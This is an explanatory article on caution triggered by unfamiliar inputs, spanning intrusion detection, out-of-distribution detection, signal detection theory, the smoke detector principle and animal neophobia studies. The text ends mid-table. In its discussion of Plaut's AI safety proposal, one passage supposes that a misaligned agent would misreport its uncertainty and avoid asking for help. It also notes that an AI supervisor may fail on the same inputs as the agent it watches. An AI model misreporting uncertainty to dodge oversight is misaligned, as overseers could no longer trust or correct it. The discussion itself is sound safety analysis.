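# Caution Triggered by Anomalies: Responding to Unfamiliar Threats Before Their Source Is Known

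## What does it mean to be cautious about unfamiliar inputs?

A person, animal or machine shows caution triggered by anomalies when it treats an unfamiliar situation as a reason for care, before anyone knows what caused the situation or whether it will do harm. Biologists study such caution in animals, and security engineers have built it into computer systems since the 1980s. More recently it has been proposed for artificial intelligence, and Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* makes a simple case for it.

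Engineers train a robot to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. Once in use, the robot encounters a surface with a vase on it. Breaking the vase might be bad, good, or unimportant, and all three possibilities fit the training data equally well. A more intelligent robot would have the same problem, because the data doesn't contain the answer. The engineers could add vases to the training, but that would resolve only this case, and new situations will keep arising after training ends. Plaut therefore proposes steps that don't require the robot to know the vase's value. The robot should detect when it is outside its past experience, ask a person for help, and do nothing (or something simple and safe) until help arrives.

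The proposal combines noticing that an input is unfamiliar with responding cautiously, and either ability can fail without the other. A robot might recognize that the vase is strange but carry on, or it might have an excellent stopping routine that never starts because it didn't recognize the vase as strange. Researchers call an input *in-distribution* when it is like the inputs a system was trained on, or those someone used to define what is normal for it. An input unlike those is *out-of-distribution*.

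### Known threats and departures from normal

Security software can detect intruders in two ways. Misuse detection compares current activity with signatures, which are stored patterns of past attacks. Anomaly detection looks for unusual system behavior, on the assumption that even an unknown kind of attack will cause some. A signature match identifies the attack, so the operator knows at once how to respond, but misuse detection misses attacks that nobody has recorded. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack the first time anyone uses it, but it doesn't identify the attack, and it also flags harmless changes such as a software update or a shift in somebody's working habits. Many systems combine the two.

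Anomaly detection in computer security goes back largely to Dorothy Denning's "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (1987), which proposed keeping a profile of each user's normal behaviour and reporting departures from it. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues profiled programs instead of users. They modelled their method on the immune system, which can react to foreign particles that the body has never met. They recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system) of the mail program sendmail while it handled 112 test messages, chosen to cover as much normal variety as possible. Over 1.5 million calls yielded only about 1,500 short-range patterns, and further normal running added almost none. When the team then ran known attacks against sendmail, between 0.3 and 4.2 per cent of the patterns in the resulting traces were absent from the record of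 normal behaviour, which had been built without any attack data. The results were preliminary, since the test messages were artificial and the team had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use, where false alarms would matter most.

### From input to response

In the same work, Forrest and colleagues slid a short window along a program's calls and recorded which call followed which at a distance of one, two or three places. In their worked example, a normal run has eight calls, and a new run differs from it in one call. That change produces four pairings absent from the record, out of a possible eighteen, or 22 per cent. This percentage is a *novelty score*, a measure of how unlike past experience an input is. A system raises an *alarm* when the score exceeds a set *threshold*. The team only reported scores, but noted that a working system would need a threshold.

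A novelty score of 22 per cent does not mean a 22 per cent chance of attack. That would require a *calibrated probability*, one that matches how often the event occurs. If a system gives a set of inputs a one-in-five chance of being threats, about a fifth of them should turn out to be threats. An engineer can still set a workable threshold on an uncalibrated score.

An anomaly alarm indicates only that something is unfamiliar, not what caused it or whether harm will follow. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) start their design from this limitation. They add a second layer that shows a human operator the AI system's internal operations, so the operator can tell a failure from a successful adaptation to something new.

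*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions human intervention and safe fallback mechanisms as responses to an alarm. A *fallback* is a simple course of action, known to be safe, that the system takes instead of its usual one. A system *abstains* when it declines to act or takes the fallback, and it *escalates* when it hands the decision to a person or a more capable system. The coffee robot abstains when it stops moving its arm and escalates when it calls its owner into the kitchen.

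### Unfamiliar, uncertain, wrong and dangerous

An input is unfamiliar when it differs from past experience. A system is uncertain when it cannot decide between possible answers, and wrong when its answer is false. A situation is dangerous when acting in it could do serious harm. People confuse these four properties in everyday speech and in a good deal of research.

Even a familiar event can be uncertain, as in Plaut's example of a coin flip. A model can also be confident about an input unlike anything it has seen. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. Given a picture of an airplane, it may confidently answer "dog" if the picture contains features that separate dogs from cats. They measured how often fourteen image models make this kind of mistake, using each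 model's own uncertainty as the novelty score. With the threshold set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed as familiar, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed, on average.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, recommends uncertainty as the best method for detecting unfamiliar inputs because it directly measures a model's knowledge about the prediction at hand. The part of uncertainty that comes from lack of data should be near zero inside the training set and high outside it. Li and colleagues argue that even this part concerns only which of the known labels applies. It shrinks as the training data grow, so a classifier trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would have almost none left, though a picture of an airplane would still be unfamiliar to it. Their argument seems right as a matter of definition, but uncertainty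 can still serve as a rough proxy for unfamiliarity. Plaut uses it this way for language models, since most developers do not publish the training data needed to measure novelty directly.

The difference between an input that is unfamiliar and one the model gets wrong matters more in practice. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting novelty very well can give a false impression of safety, and that engineers should judge a monitor by which of the model's mistakes it catches. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) report numbers in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* from a model that locates the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. Their novelty monitor measures four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any property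 falls at the extremes of its range in the training images.

The model made errors on 20 per cent of 2,212 ordinary test images. The monitor rejected 19 per cent of the images, and the model was wrong on 21 per cent of those. Rejecting images at random would have done nearly as well. The monitor is deliberately simple, but the result shows that this kind of strangeness can have little to do with error.

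The team then degraded the images. Under light random noise, the model still handled 68 per cent of them correctly, but the novelty monitor rejected practically all of them, including about 1,500 that were unfamiliar but harmless. Under heavy noise, the monitor again rejected everything, which was mostly justified because the model failed on 82 per cent. A different monitor, which checked the model's internal activity for signs of error, had caught as many mistakes on the ordinary images while rejecting fewer than half as many images that the model handled correctly. But under heavy noise it missed nearly all the errors, so a monitor that looks for errors cannot simply replace one that looks for novelty.

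An error need not be dangerous either. Software that mistakes a dog for a truck is harmless in a photo album but could do great harm in a car. Familiar inputs can also be dangerous. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who logs in with another user's password, since the monitored programs would run as they always do. They also expected it to miss someone who steals a file just before a program restricts access to it, because the program still makes its normal calls in the normal order and the novelty score stays low.

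### Changes of meaning and changes of appearance

Inputs can differ from the training data through a *semantic shift*, a change in meaning that typically introduces a new category, or a *covariate shift*, a change in appearance that leaves the categories the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle but has no category for bicycles, and covariate shift with a system deployed at night, where the objects are familiar but performance will probably fall. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses the same distinction to organise several fields that developed under different names, including anomaly detection and novelty detection.

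Hodge and colleagues use probabilities to distinguish covariate shifts from semantic shifts, where *x* is an input and *y* is its correct label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while *p(y|x)*, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Semantic shifts include new labels and what they call concept shift, where *p(x)* stays the same and *p(y|x)* changes. Checking inputs for novelty cannot reveal concept shift. For example, if an authority changed the rule that a common road sign stands for, every camera image would look as it did before, and no detector that examines images alone could register the change.

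Researchers disagree about whether a covariate shift should trigger an alarm. Flehmig and colleagues note that flagging such shifts can produce many false alarms on inputs that a robust system ought to handle. Li and colleagues add that designers build image models to ignore changes in appearance, so using the same models' outputs to detect those changes works against the design. The runway experiment supports both sides, since its noise and blur were covariate shifts, and the model often still worked when they were light but mostly failed when they were heavy. The vase is a semantic case, because the robot lacks information about what people value, which better lighting would not provide.

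### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

With a threshold in place, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Real threat** | Hit | Miss |
| **Harmless input** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The table comes from signal detection theory, which Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* traces to two 1954 papers. Textbooks on the theory call the last cell a correct rejection. The *miss rate* is the share of real threats that raise no alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs that raise one.

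Neither rate means much alone. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a Boston commission that reviewed 10,000 medical cases and judged that doctors had handled 100 of them very badly. Patients had sued in only 20 of those 100. Critics concluded that too few people sue, but they had looked only at hits and misses. If 9,000 of the other 9,900 cases had also led to lawsuits, only about one suit in 450 would have had good cause. The share of all inputs that are real threats, here 1 per cent, is the *base rate*. The share of alarms caused by real threats, about 0.2 per cent in this hypothetical, is the *alarm precision*.

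Two bell curves along a line of novelty scores can show what moving the threshold does. One shows how often harmless inputs receive each score, and the other, further to the right, shows the same for real threats. The curves overlap because some harmless inputs look odd and some threats look ordinary. The threshold is a vertical line through both curves. Harmless inputs to its right are false alarms, and threats to its left are misses. Moving the line right reduces false alarms but increases misses, and moving it left does the reverse.

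In the standard model, both curves have the same width, and *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between their peaks divided by that width. The figures below come from this model, with scores in units of the width and the harmless curve centred on zero.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate, *d′* = 1 | Miss rate, *d′* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 69% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 0.6% |
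| 1.5 | 7% | 69% | 7% |

In the *d′* = 1 column, fewer false alarms mean more misses. Across the bottom row, misses fall from 69 to 7 per cent while the false alarm rate stays the same. Only better information can produce that improvement. In Heeger's example, a radiologist orders a second kind of scan, which pushes the two curves further apart. Reducing the noise in the measurement would also help, by making both curves narrower. Real novelty scores need not follow bell curves, but the trade-off remains wherever the two groups overlap. For the intruder with a borrowed password, the curves coincide, so no threshold works better than any other.

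The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the hit rate, which is one minus the miss rate, against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low. A detector with no information traces the diagonal, and a perfect one reaches the top left corner, where it catches every threat without a false alarm. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, which is 0.5 for a detector with no information and 1 for a perfect one. Li and colleagues trained a model on airplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what separates a dog from a cat. When they used the model's internal features to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar, the area was 0.537.

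The area under the curve describes the detector but doesn't determine where on the curve to operate. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means a second look at a suitcase and a miss may mean a bomb on an aircraft. This difference in consequences favors a low threshold, while the rarity of bombs favors a high one.

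## When is caution worth its cost if the threat is unknown?

A baggage screener can use a single inequality to weigh the harm of a missed bomb against the rarity of bombs. Randolph Nesse, a researcher in evolutionary medicine, has used the same inequality to explain why vomiting, coughing, panic and other bodily defenses so often start when nothing is wrong. He calls the idea the *smoke detector principle*. People tolerate a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast because a less sensitive one might also miss a fire.

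### The smoke detector principle

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers whether to run from a noise that a lion might have made. Call the cost of running *C*, and the cost of an attack on someone who stayed put *H*. Running costs *C* whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs *H* if there is a lion and nothing if there isn't, so if the probability of a lion is *p*, staying costs *p* × *H* on average. If running protects completely, it is the cheaper choice when

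*p* > *C* / *H*

In Nesse's example, running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Running is therefore worthwhile whenever a noise has more than a 1 per cent chance of being a lion. The same reasoning applies to other threats, and the ratio of the effort of caution to the harm it prevents can also determine when a language model hands a decision to a person.

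Nesse adds that 99 per cent of responses will then be false alarms, but that is true only of responses to noises exactly at the threshold. The animal also runs from louder noises, which might have a 30 per cent chance of being a lion, so false alarms must make up a smaller share of all its responses. How much smaller depends on how often noises of each loudness occur. Nesse's earlier *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005) gives figures for a harm 1,000 times as bad as the response itself, using the standard model with *d′* = 2. At the threshold, 999 flights in 1,000 are false alarms. But if half of all cues come from real danger, only 50 per cent of all flights are false alarms. If a tenth do, the figure is 89 per cent, and it falls to 65 per cent when *d′* rises to 4.

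A well-set threshold can therefore produce many false alarms, but so can a badly set one, so counting false alarms isn't enough to tell them apart. Nesse could find no data on how strongly real dangers and harmless events set off any biological defense. The principle explains why frequent false alarms might be normal, but it doesn't show that any particular animal or anxious person has the best possible rate of them.

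### Partial protection and several threats at once

Few responses protect completely. If the harm is *H₀* without the response and *H₁* despite it, the response only saves the difference, and the rule becomes

*p* > *C* / (*H₀* − *H₁*)

If running only halves the loss from a lion attack, to 5,000 calories, the threshold doubles to 2 per cent. If running makes no difference to the outcome, it isn't justified, however likely a lion is.

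Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, writes the rule as a sum over possible harms, which is the form that matters when the threat is unknown. Suppose a noise has a 0.4 per cent chance each of being a lion, a leopard or a hyena, and any of them would do harm equivalent to 10,000 calories. No single animal reaches the 1 per cent threshold. But if running protects against all three, it saves 120 calories on average and uses 100, so the listener should run without working out which animal it is.

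This calculation works only because running helps in every case. Brilot, Bateson and colleagues (2012), in *When Is General Wariness Favored in Avoiding Multiple Predator Types?*, modelled a small bird that might be near a cat or a hawk. The bird can keep feeding, fly into a tall tree to avoid a cat, or fly into dense cover to avoid a hawk. In their baseline case, a successful escape costs 1, and meeting a predator costs 10 whether the bird does nothing or makes the wrong move. With these costs, the bird should treat the two dangers separately, so more cats are no reason to flee sooner from hawks. General wariness, in which the risk of one predator lowers the threshold for responding to the other, is useful mainly when the wrong move is still better than doing nothing.

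In Brilot and colleagues' model, trouble telling the predators apart did not by itself make general wariness worthwhile, though they had expected it to. If each escape works against only one predator, a confused bird should still use the escape that works against the more likely one. Not knowing the cause is therefore a poor argument for general caution unless some response works against many causes. Stopping is often such a response, because a robot arm that stays still won't break the vase, whatever the vase is worth. But the bird in the model knows that its world contains cats and hawks. If nobody has thought of a threat, we can only guess whether the response would help against it.

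### How much unfamiliarity adds

The rule needs a probability of danger, and an anomaly alarm doesn't supply one. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, can supply it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes odds of 1 to 9,999:

odds of a threat, given an unfamiliar input = base-rate odds × (share of threats that look unfamiliar ÷ share of harmless inputs that look unfamiliar)

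The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is a threat, and half of threats look unfamiliar but only 1 per cent of harmless inputs do. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the odds that an unfamiliar input is a threat are 50 to 9,999, or about 1 to 200.

In a hypothetical set of a million inputs, 100 are threats, and 50 of those look unfamiliar. The other 999,900 are harmless, and 9,999 of those look unfamiliar. The probability that an unfamiliar input is a threat is therefore 50 in 10,049, or about 0.5 per cent. For a familiar input, it is 50 in 989,951, or about 0.005 per cent. An unfamiliar input is about 50 times more likely to be a threat than the base rate of 0.01 per cent, but the probability is still very small.

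Whether that changes what anyone should do depends on *C* / *H*. The table assumes a response that protects completely.

| Harm, as a multiple of the cost of responding | *C* / *H* | Unfamiliar input | Familiar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Carry on | Carry on |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Respond | Carry on |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | Respond | Respond |

With the values in Nesse's lion example (top row), even an unfamiliar input isn't worth a response. In the bottom row, the harm is so great that the agent should take the precaution every time, and a novelty detector could only lead it to skip the precaution. Novelty changes the decision only when *C* / *H* is between 0.005 and 0.5 per cent, that is, when the harm is between about 200 and 20,000 times the cost of the response.

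The range shrinks as more harmless inputs look unfamiliar. If 10 per cent of them did instead of 1 per cent, an unfamiliar input would be a threat only 0.05 per cent of the time, and the upper limit would fall to a tenth of what it was. If threats and harmless inputs looked unfamiliar equally often, unfamiliarity would not help identify threats. If attackers took enough care to look ordinary, the likelihood ratio would drop below 1, and an unfamiliar input would be less likely to be a threat than a familiar one.

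An engineer can measure how often harmless inputs look unfamiliar by running the detector on ordinary traffic. Measuring how often threats look unfamiliar is much harder, because the threats that matter here haven't happened yet. The best available substitute is checking how strange past threats would have looked when they first appeared, as Forrest and colleagues did by comparing known attacks with a record that contained no attacks. This assumes that future threats will look about as strange as past ones did, but a clever attacker has good reason to make new attacks look less strange.

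### More errors at a lower cost

In the middle row of the table, an agent that ignores every input makes 100 errors in a million inputs, all of them missed threats. An agent that responds to every unfamiliar input makes 10,049, almost all of them false alarms. But if each response counts as a loss of 1 and each missed threat as a loss of 1,000, the first agent loses 100,000 and the second only about 60,000, despite making about 100 times as many errors.

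In *Error Management Theory*, the psychologists Haselton and Buss (2000) argue that where one kind of mistake has regularly been more harmful than the other over evolutionary time, natural selection should favor a bias in human judgment toward the less harmful mistake, even if it leads to more mistakes overall. They compare such biases to how engineers set fire alarms. Johnson and colleagues (2013) see the same problem in public decisions, such as how strong an earthquake a nuclear plant should withstand.

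The theory doesn't always favor caution. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) consider an animal that has to tell snakes from sticks, where there are nine sticks for every snake. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the animal should stay put unless a snake is at least nine times as likely as a stick to produce the shape it sees. So when snakes are rare and fairly harmless, the best policy is biased against detecting them. If missing a snake is 50 times as bad as jumping needlessly, the animal should jump even at a shape that a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce.

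Haselton and Buss applied the theory to courtship. They reasoned that a missed sexual opportunity was worse for ancestral men than a failed approach, so men should tend to overestimate women's interest. They also reasoned that desertion was a serious danger for ancestral women, so women should underestimate men's commitment. In a study of 217 undergraduates, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and men rated it at 4.0. The gap is in the predicted direction, but the study didn't independently measure the men's commitment, so it couldn't show that the women were the ones in error.

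McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, make the more basic objection that error management theory confuses biased behavior with biased belief. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. But a person who runs from a noise that has a 1 per cent chance of being a lion may correctly believe that the chance is 1 per cent. Likewise, the body may cough at harmless things because coughing does much less harm than disease, without processing information in a distorted way. On this view, error management adds nothing to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

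McKay and Efferson think the theory can make a distinct claim if something prevents accurate belief, perhaps because the brain circuits for it would use too much energy. An exaggerated sense of danger could then have the same effect as a low threshold. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues similarly distinguish biases in cognition, which can be optimal, from biases in outcomes, which are not.

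The objection seems right, and it applies to detector design. An engineer who wants a more cautious detector can lower its threshold for acting and leave the probability accurate. Inflating the probability would have the same effect on that decision, but it would make the estimate misleading for every other purpose, such as judging whether a second, more burdensome precaution is worth taking.

### What caution costs

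The calories burned by running are often the smallest part of *C*. Most new things are harmless (99.5 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs in the example above), and some are useful. Anyone who avoids them loses the benefit and never learns that they were safe.

Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, show how missed chances to learn add up. In their model, a fox encounters a series of burrows, each containing either a rabbit or a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good surroundings and three-quarters in bad ones, and the fox initially considers good and bad surroundings equally likely. Finding a rabbit benefits the fox as much as finding a badger harms it. The fox learns what a burrow contains only by digging. Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the fox's best possible policy, taking into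 account the value of what it learns by digging.

Under that policy, after 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of foxes in good surroundings wrongly believed that their surroundings were probably bad. Only 0.2 per cent of foxes in bad surroundings made the opposite mistake. Foxes that met badgers early gave up digging, so they got no further evidence that could correct them, while overconfident foxes kept digging until meeting badgers corrected their beliefs. When the foxes could first listen for noises in the burrow, the figures were 8.8 and 4.5 per cent. *The road not taken*, a study of how people learn from experience, also found that trying to avoid a bad outcome can hinder learning.

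The policy itself is sound, since any more optimistic rule would earn the foxes less on average. Meacham and Bergstrom offer the model as a partial explanation of anxiety disorders, and argue that the smoke detector principle is incomplete because it doesn't explain why only some people become too anxious. The problem is milder for an agent that can ask questions. A robot that avoids the vase forever is in the same position as the unlucky fox, but one that asks its owner gets the missing information without touching the vase.

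Caution can also use up resources that the agent will need later. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, criticise the usual theory for treating each decision in isolation. Their simulated animal burns one unit of energy in every time step and takes in two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its reserves reach zero, and it must build up ten units to breed. As the chance of a predator rose from 5 to 20 per cent per step, the best policy required stronger evidence of danger before fleeing, whereas the single-decision theory predicts that the animal should flee more readily. An animal that flees has to forage later, when the danger will be just as great and it will be hungrier.

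When Trimmer and colleagues added a fixed risk of death from other causes, the best level of caution first rose and then fell as danger increased. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, reached a similar result for animals that listen to other species' alarm calls. Where predators are very common, these animals can do better by ignoring the calls.

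These models mainly correct how *C* is counted. The inequality still holds if *C* includes all the later losses from fleeing. Trimmer and colleagues also find that the standard result returns if fleeing doesn't drain the animal's reserves, and that readiness to flee makes sense if the danger is likely to pass soon. Waiting suits a danger that is temporary or that somebody is coming to deal with, but it won't make an agent's surroundings any more familiar if they have changed permanently.

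Some precautions do harm directly. Fever helps the body fight infection but can cause seizures if it climbs too high, and diarrhea can kill through loss of fluid. Nesse also describes heart failure, in which the heart is too weak to move enough blood. The change in pressure causes the kidneys to retain fluid, which makes the condition worse. Retaining fluid is the right response to dehydration, which was by far the most common cause of low pressure in the environment where the response evolved. Any generic response runs the same risk of being applied to a cause it doesn't suit.

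Even a harmless precaution may be a poor use of resources. Nesse's example is the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire truck will need a given hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000. He suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. He hasn't done the calculation, but he is right to compare the ban's benefit with what the meter revenue could do for fire safety.

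Nesse calls his principle a biological version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs anything a person gives up on earth by believing. The principle shares a weakness with the wager. Someone who can always imagine a larger *H* can push *C* / *H* below any probability, and then every precaution passes the test, even precautions that contradict each other. The rule is useful only if its user sets some limit on the harm and counts the possible harms of the precaution on the same scale.

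Plaut argues for caution because an agent that waits can often find out more before it makes a crucial decision, whereas one that goes ahead may do something nobody can put right. He calls such errors *irreparable* rather than irreversible, because people can make up for some errors that they can't undo. If a robot breaks an ordinary vase, for example, the owner can replace it. *H* is then the price of a vase, and if interrupting the owner at work would cost about as much, the robot might as well carry on and learn from the result. An heirloom can't be replaced, so the robot has more reason to interrupt the owner first.

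### Alternatives to caution

Plaut considers three other ways of dealing with unfamiliar situations and argues that none of them solves the problem, though he doesn't think any of them is a bad idea.

Plaut accepts that training a system on a broader range of situations probably helps, but as with the vase, it leaves other new situations uncovered. Still, one of Plaut's own examples supports broader training. Face classifiers trained mostly on white faces did badly on other faces, and the same kind of model did better, and more evenly, when its training set was racially balanced. Broader training was a better remedy there than asking for help with every unfamiliar face. It also reduces false alarms, because fewer harmless inputs look unfamiliar afterwards. In the Bayes example, cutting the share of harmless inputs that looked unfamiliar from 10 to 1 per cent made each alarm about ten times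 as likely to be real, provided that the threats didn't become more familiar too.

Another option is to rely on the system to generalize correctly, which AI systems sometimes do. Plaut replies that training can fail to determine which goal is right, as it did with the vase. In a simple video game called CoinRun, an agent learned to jump over obstacles and reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, so its training never distinguished getting the coin from going right. By the end of training, it succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent cleared the obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall.

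The strength of this argument depends on what else the system knows. Unlike the coffee robot, a system that has learned from a large body of text has plenty of evidence that people want their vases intact, and it would probably guess correctly. But it can't infer from general knowledge that this particular owner has long hoped someone would break the vase. Plaut's argument shows that such gaps will always exist, but not how often they lead to serious harm. A defender of generalization can reasonably ask for an estimate of that frequency before accepting the drawbacks of caution.

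The remaining alternative is constant supervision. Plaut objects that there won't be enough people to watch every system, and that people may react too slowly to check each action beforehand. A second AI system could supervise instead, but it might misgeneralize as well. A defender of supervision can answer that the supervisor doesn't have to be perfect as long as it makes different mistakes. If agent and supervisor each missed one threat in ten, independently, the pair would miss one in a hundred. But independence can't be counted on when the systems have learned from similar data, and both may fail on the same strange input.

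Plaut prefers supervision that the agent requests, because it saves much human effort. In the Bayes example, a person who checks only the unfamiliar inputs looks at about 1 per cent of all inputs. But that person sees only half of the threats, because the agent never asks about the rest, whereas a person supervising constantly would see them all. Plaut also expects requests to overwhelm the supervisors if each person has too many agents to supervise. He thinks developers shouldn't deploy agents for high-stakes work unless people can at least partly supervise them. Since commercial pressure may lead developers to do so anyway, he also studies how agents can be cautious without help.

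All of this assumes that the agent is willing to ask for help. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from those its designers intended, would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. But he intends the method as part of training, not as a way to catch misbehavior in a finished system. The designer would make the agent uncertain about its own true objective, so that asking for help also serves the agent's purposes. If that training fails, people will need to supervise the agent without waiting for it to ask.

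## Does fear of the unfamiliar protect animals?

The lions and foxes in the previous section were part of models whose probabilities somebody had chosen, but biologists can also test general caution on real prey. They expose some animals to danger early in life and keep others safe, then put each with a predator it has never met and record which ones survive. Much of this work uses small fish and tadpoles, because many of them hatch unable to recognize particular predators and can learn to only if they survive the first few encounters.

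Biologists call fear of new things *neophobia*. Szabo and Ringler (2022), in *Fear of the new?*, describe it as hesitating to approach, or completely avoiding, something never encountered before. An experimenter might time how long an animal takes to approach food beside a strange object, or to enter a place it has never been. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, warn that such measures reflect motivation as well as fear. In one field study, wild rats showed no neophobia, perhaps because they wanted the food badly enough to approach anyway.

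### How danger produces fear of new things

When a predator tears a fish's skin, chemicals called *alarm cues* leak into the water and frighten other fish of the same species that smell them. An alarm cue shows that an attack has happened nearby, but not what attacked. A fish that smells an alarm cue together with the odor of a pike can learn to fear pike from that one experience. A fish that keeps smelling alarm cues with no sign of the attacker may start to fear new things in general.

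*Living in a risky world*, a study of a coral reef fish, describes a 2013 experiment in which Brown and colleagues exposed fish and amphibian larvae to alarm cues several times a day for four days. The animals then showed fear of any new odor, while animals of the same species that had lived in safe conditions did not.

Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, tried a similar treatment on fish whose ancestors had lived in laboratories for generations. Three times a day for five days, they injected a dilute extract of zebrafish skin into some tanks to simulate danger, and plain water into others. A day later, they put 60 of the fish, one at a time, into an unfamiliar tank for eight minutes. Fish exposed to the extract swam less, stayed nearer the bottom and took longer to venture to the top.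 The other fish swam farther in the second four minutes than in the first, as if getting used to the tank, but the exposed fish did not.

In a second experiment, 80 fish had half an hour to settle in before the team added either plain water or water in which rainbow trout had been living. Fish with a dangerous background showed much more fear after the trout odor than after plain water. Fish with a safe background ignored both, so an inborn fear of trout can't explain the result. But the experiment didn't include a familiar, harmless odor for comparison, so it can't rule out that danger had made the fish afraid of all smells, not just unfamiliar ones.

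The amount of danger matters too. Crane, Feyten and colleagues (2020), in *The propensity for re-triggered predation fear in a prey fish*, studied guppies from a stretch of river in Trinidad that has no aquatic predators of adult guppies. They gave some guppies nine standard doses of alarm cue, some one standard dose, and some a single dose nine times as strong. A day later, guppies that had received nine doses or the single strong dose feared a new odor, but one standard dose was not enough to cause this fear.

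After eight days, the guppies that had received nine doses still feared new odors, while those that had received one strong dose did not. But when the team gave the strong-dose guppies a standard dose on the seventh day, their fear came back. The same dose had no such effect on guppies that had previously received only one standard dose. Crane, Feyten and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks lead a fish to expect more, whereas a single attack might be an isolated event.

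Bayes' rule helps explain this pattern. If recent attacks are a sign that predators are common, they raise the base rate of danger, so a new odor is more likely to belong to a predator. In the earlier example, an unfamiliar input was a threat 0.5 per cent of the time. If threats became ten times as common, that figure would rise to about 5 per cent, and a precaution would be worth taking against much smaller harms.

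The simulated animal that Trimmer and colleagues studied became harder to frighten as danger rose, because it couldn't keep missing meals. Many real prey seem able to be more cautious. An article on Oxford University Press's blog reports that various aquatic animals from places with many kinds of predator strongly avoid a new cue, while members of the same species from safer places are indifferent to it.

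Studies have found conflicting effects of age on the response. In *Risk-induced neophobia is constrained by ontogeny in juvenile convict cichlids* (2016), cichlids exposed to danger as eggs and new hatchlings still reacted to trout odor 21 days later. Juveniles reacted a day after exposure but not after 21 days, and adults showed no induced fear. Yet the zebrafish and guppies in the experiments above were adults. *Patterns of predator neophobia* (Crane and Ferrari, 2017) combined results from many species and found that induced neophobia was weaker in juveniles, the reverse of the cichlid result. It was also weaker in animals higher up the food chain, which have fewer predators. Otherwise, its strength was similar across animal groups and for new odors, objects and places.

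### Why survival depends on how the predator hunts

Fear doesn't necessarily make an animal safer, and only a few experiments have tested whether it does. For *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators*, Crane, Chivers and Ferrari (2018) collected eight clutches of wood frog eggs in Alberta. Twice a day until just before hatching, they injected an extract of crushed tadpoles around half of each clutch and plain water around the other half. About two weeks after hatching, they put the tadpoles one at a time into small containers with either a fishing spider, which seizes prey at the surface of the water, or an adult diving beetle, which hunts below it. They used 13 spiders and 13 beetles, and gave every predator one tadpole from each group, two days apart and in random order.

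After 36 hours with the spiders, significantly more of the exposed tadpoles were alive, and they had survived nearly twice as long as the others. Exposed tadpoles also seemed to spend more time at the bottom, while the others swam up within the spiders' reach more often, though the team didn't measure this. Larger spiders caught the exposed tadpoles sooner than smaller spiders did, perhaps because they could reach farther.

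These numbers are small. The published test statistic matches a result in which five spiders ate only the unexposed tadpole, none ate only the exposed one, and the other eight ate both or neither. If exposure made no difference, all five spiders that ate only one tadpole would choose the same type about one time in 16. The finding therefore depends partly on support from other studies.

Background made no difference to survival over 18 hours with the beetles. The team had expected both predators to lie in wait for their prey, and had predicted that exposed tadpoles would do better against both. To explain the result, they watched each beetle for ten minutes with a new tadpole. Three beetles chased and caught theirs, and the rest spent a little over half the time chasing.

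The team concluded that the benefit of fear depends on how the predator hunts. Two earlier studies they describe also suggest this. Benard and Fordyce exposed western toad tadpoles to alarm cues, and the other experiment did the same with wood frogs. The table combines the three studies.

| Tadpole | Unfamiliar predator | How it hunts | Survival after exposure to alarm cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western toad | Dragonfly nymph | Ambush | Higher |
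| Western toad | Diving beetle larva | Ambush | Higher |
| Western toad | Giant water bug | Ambush and pursuit | No clear difference |
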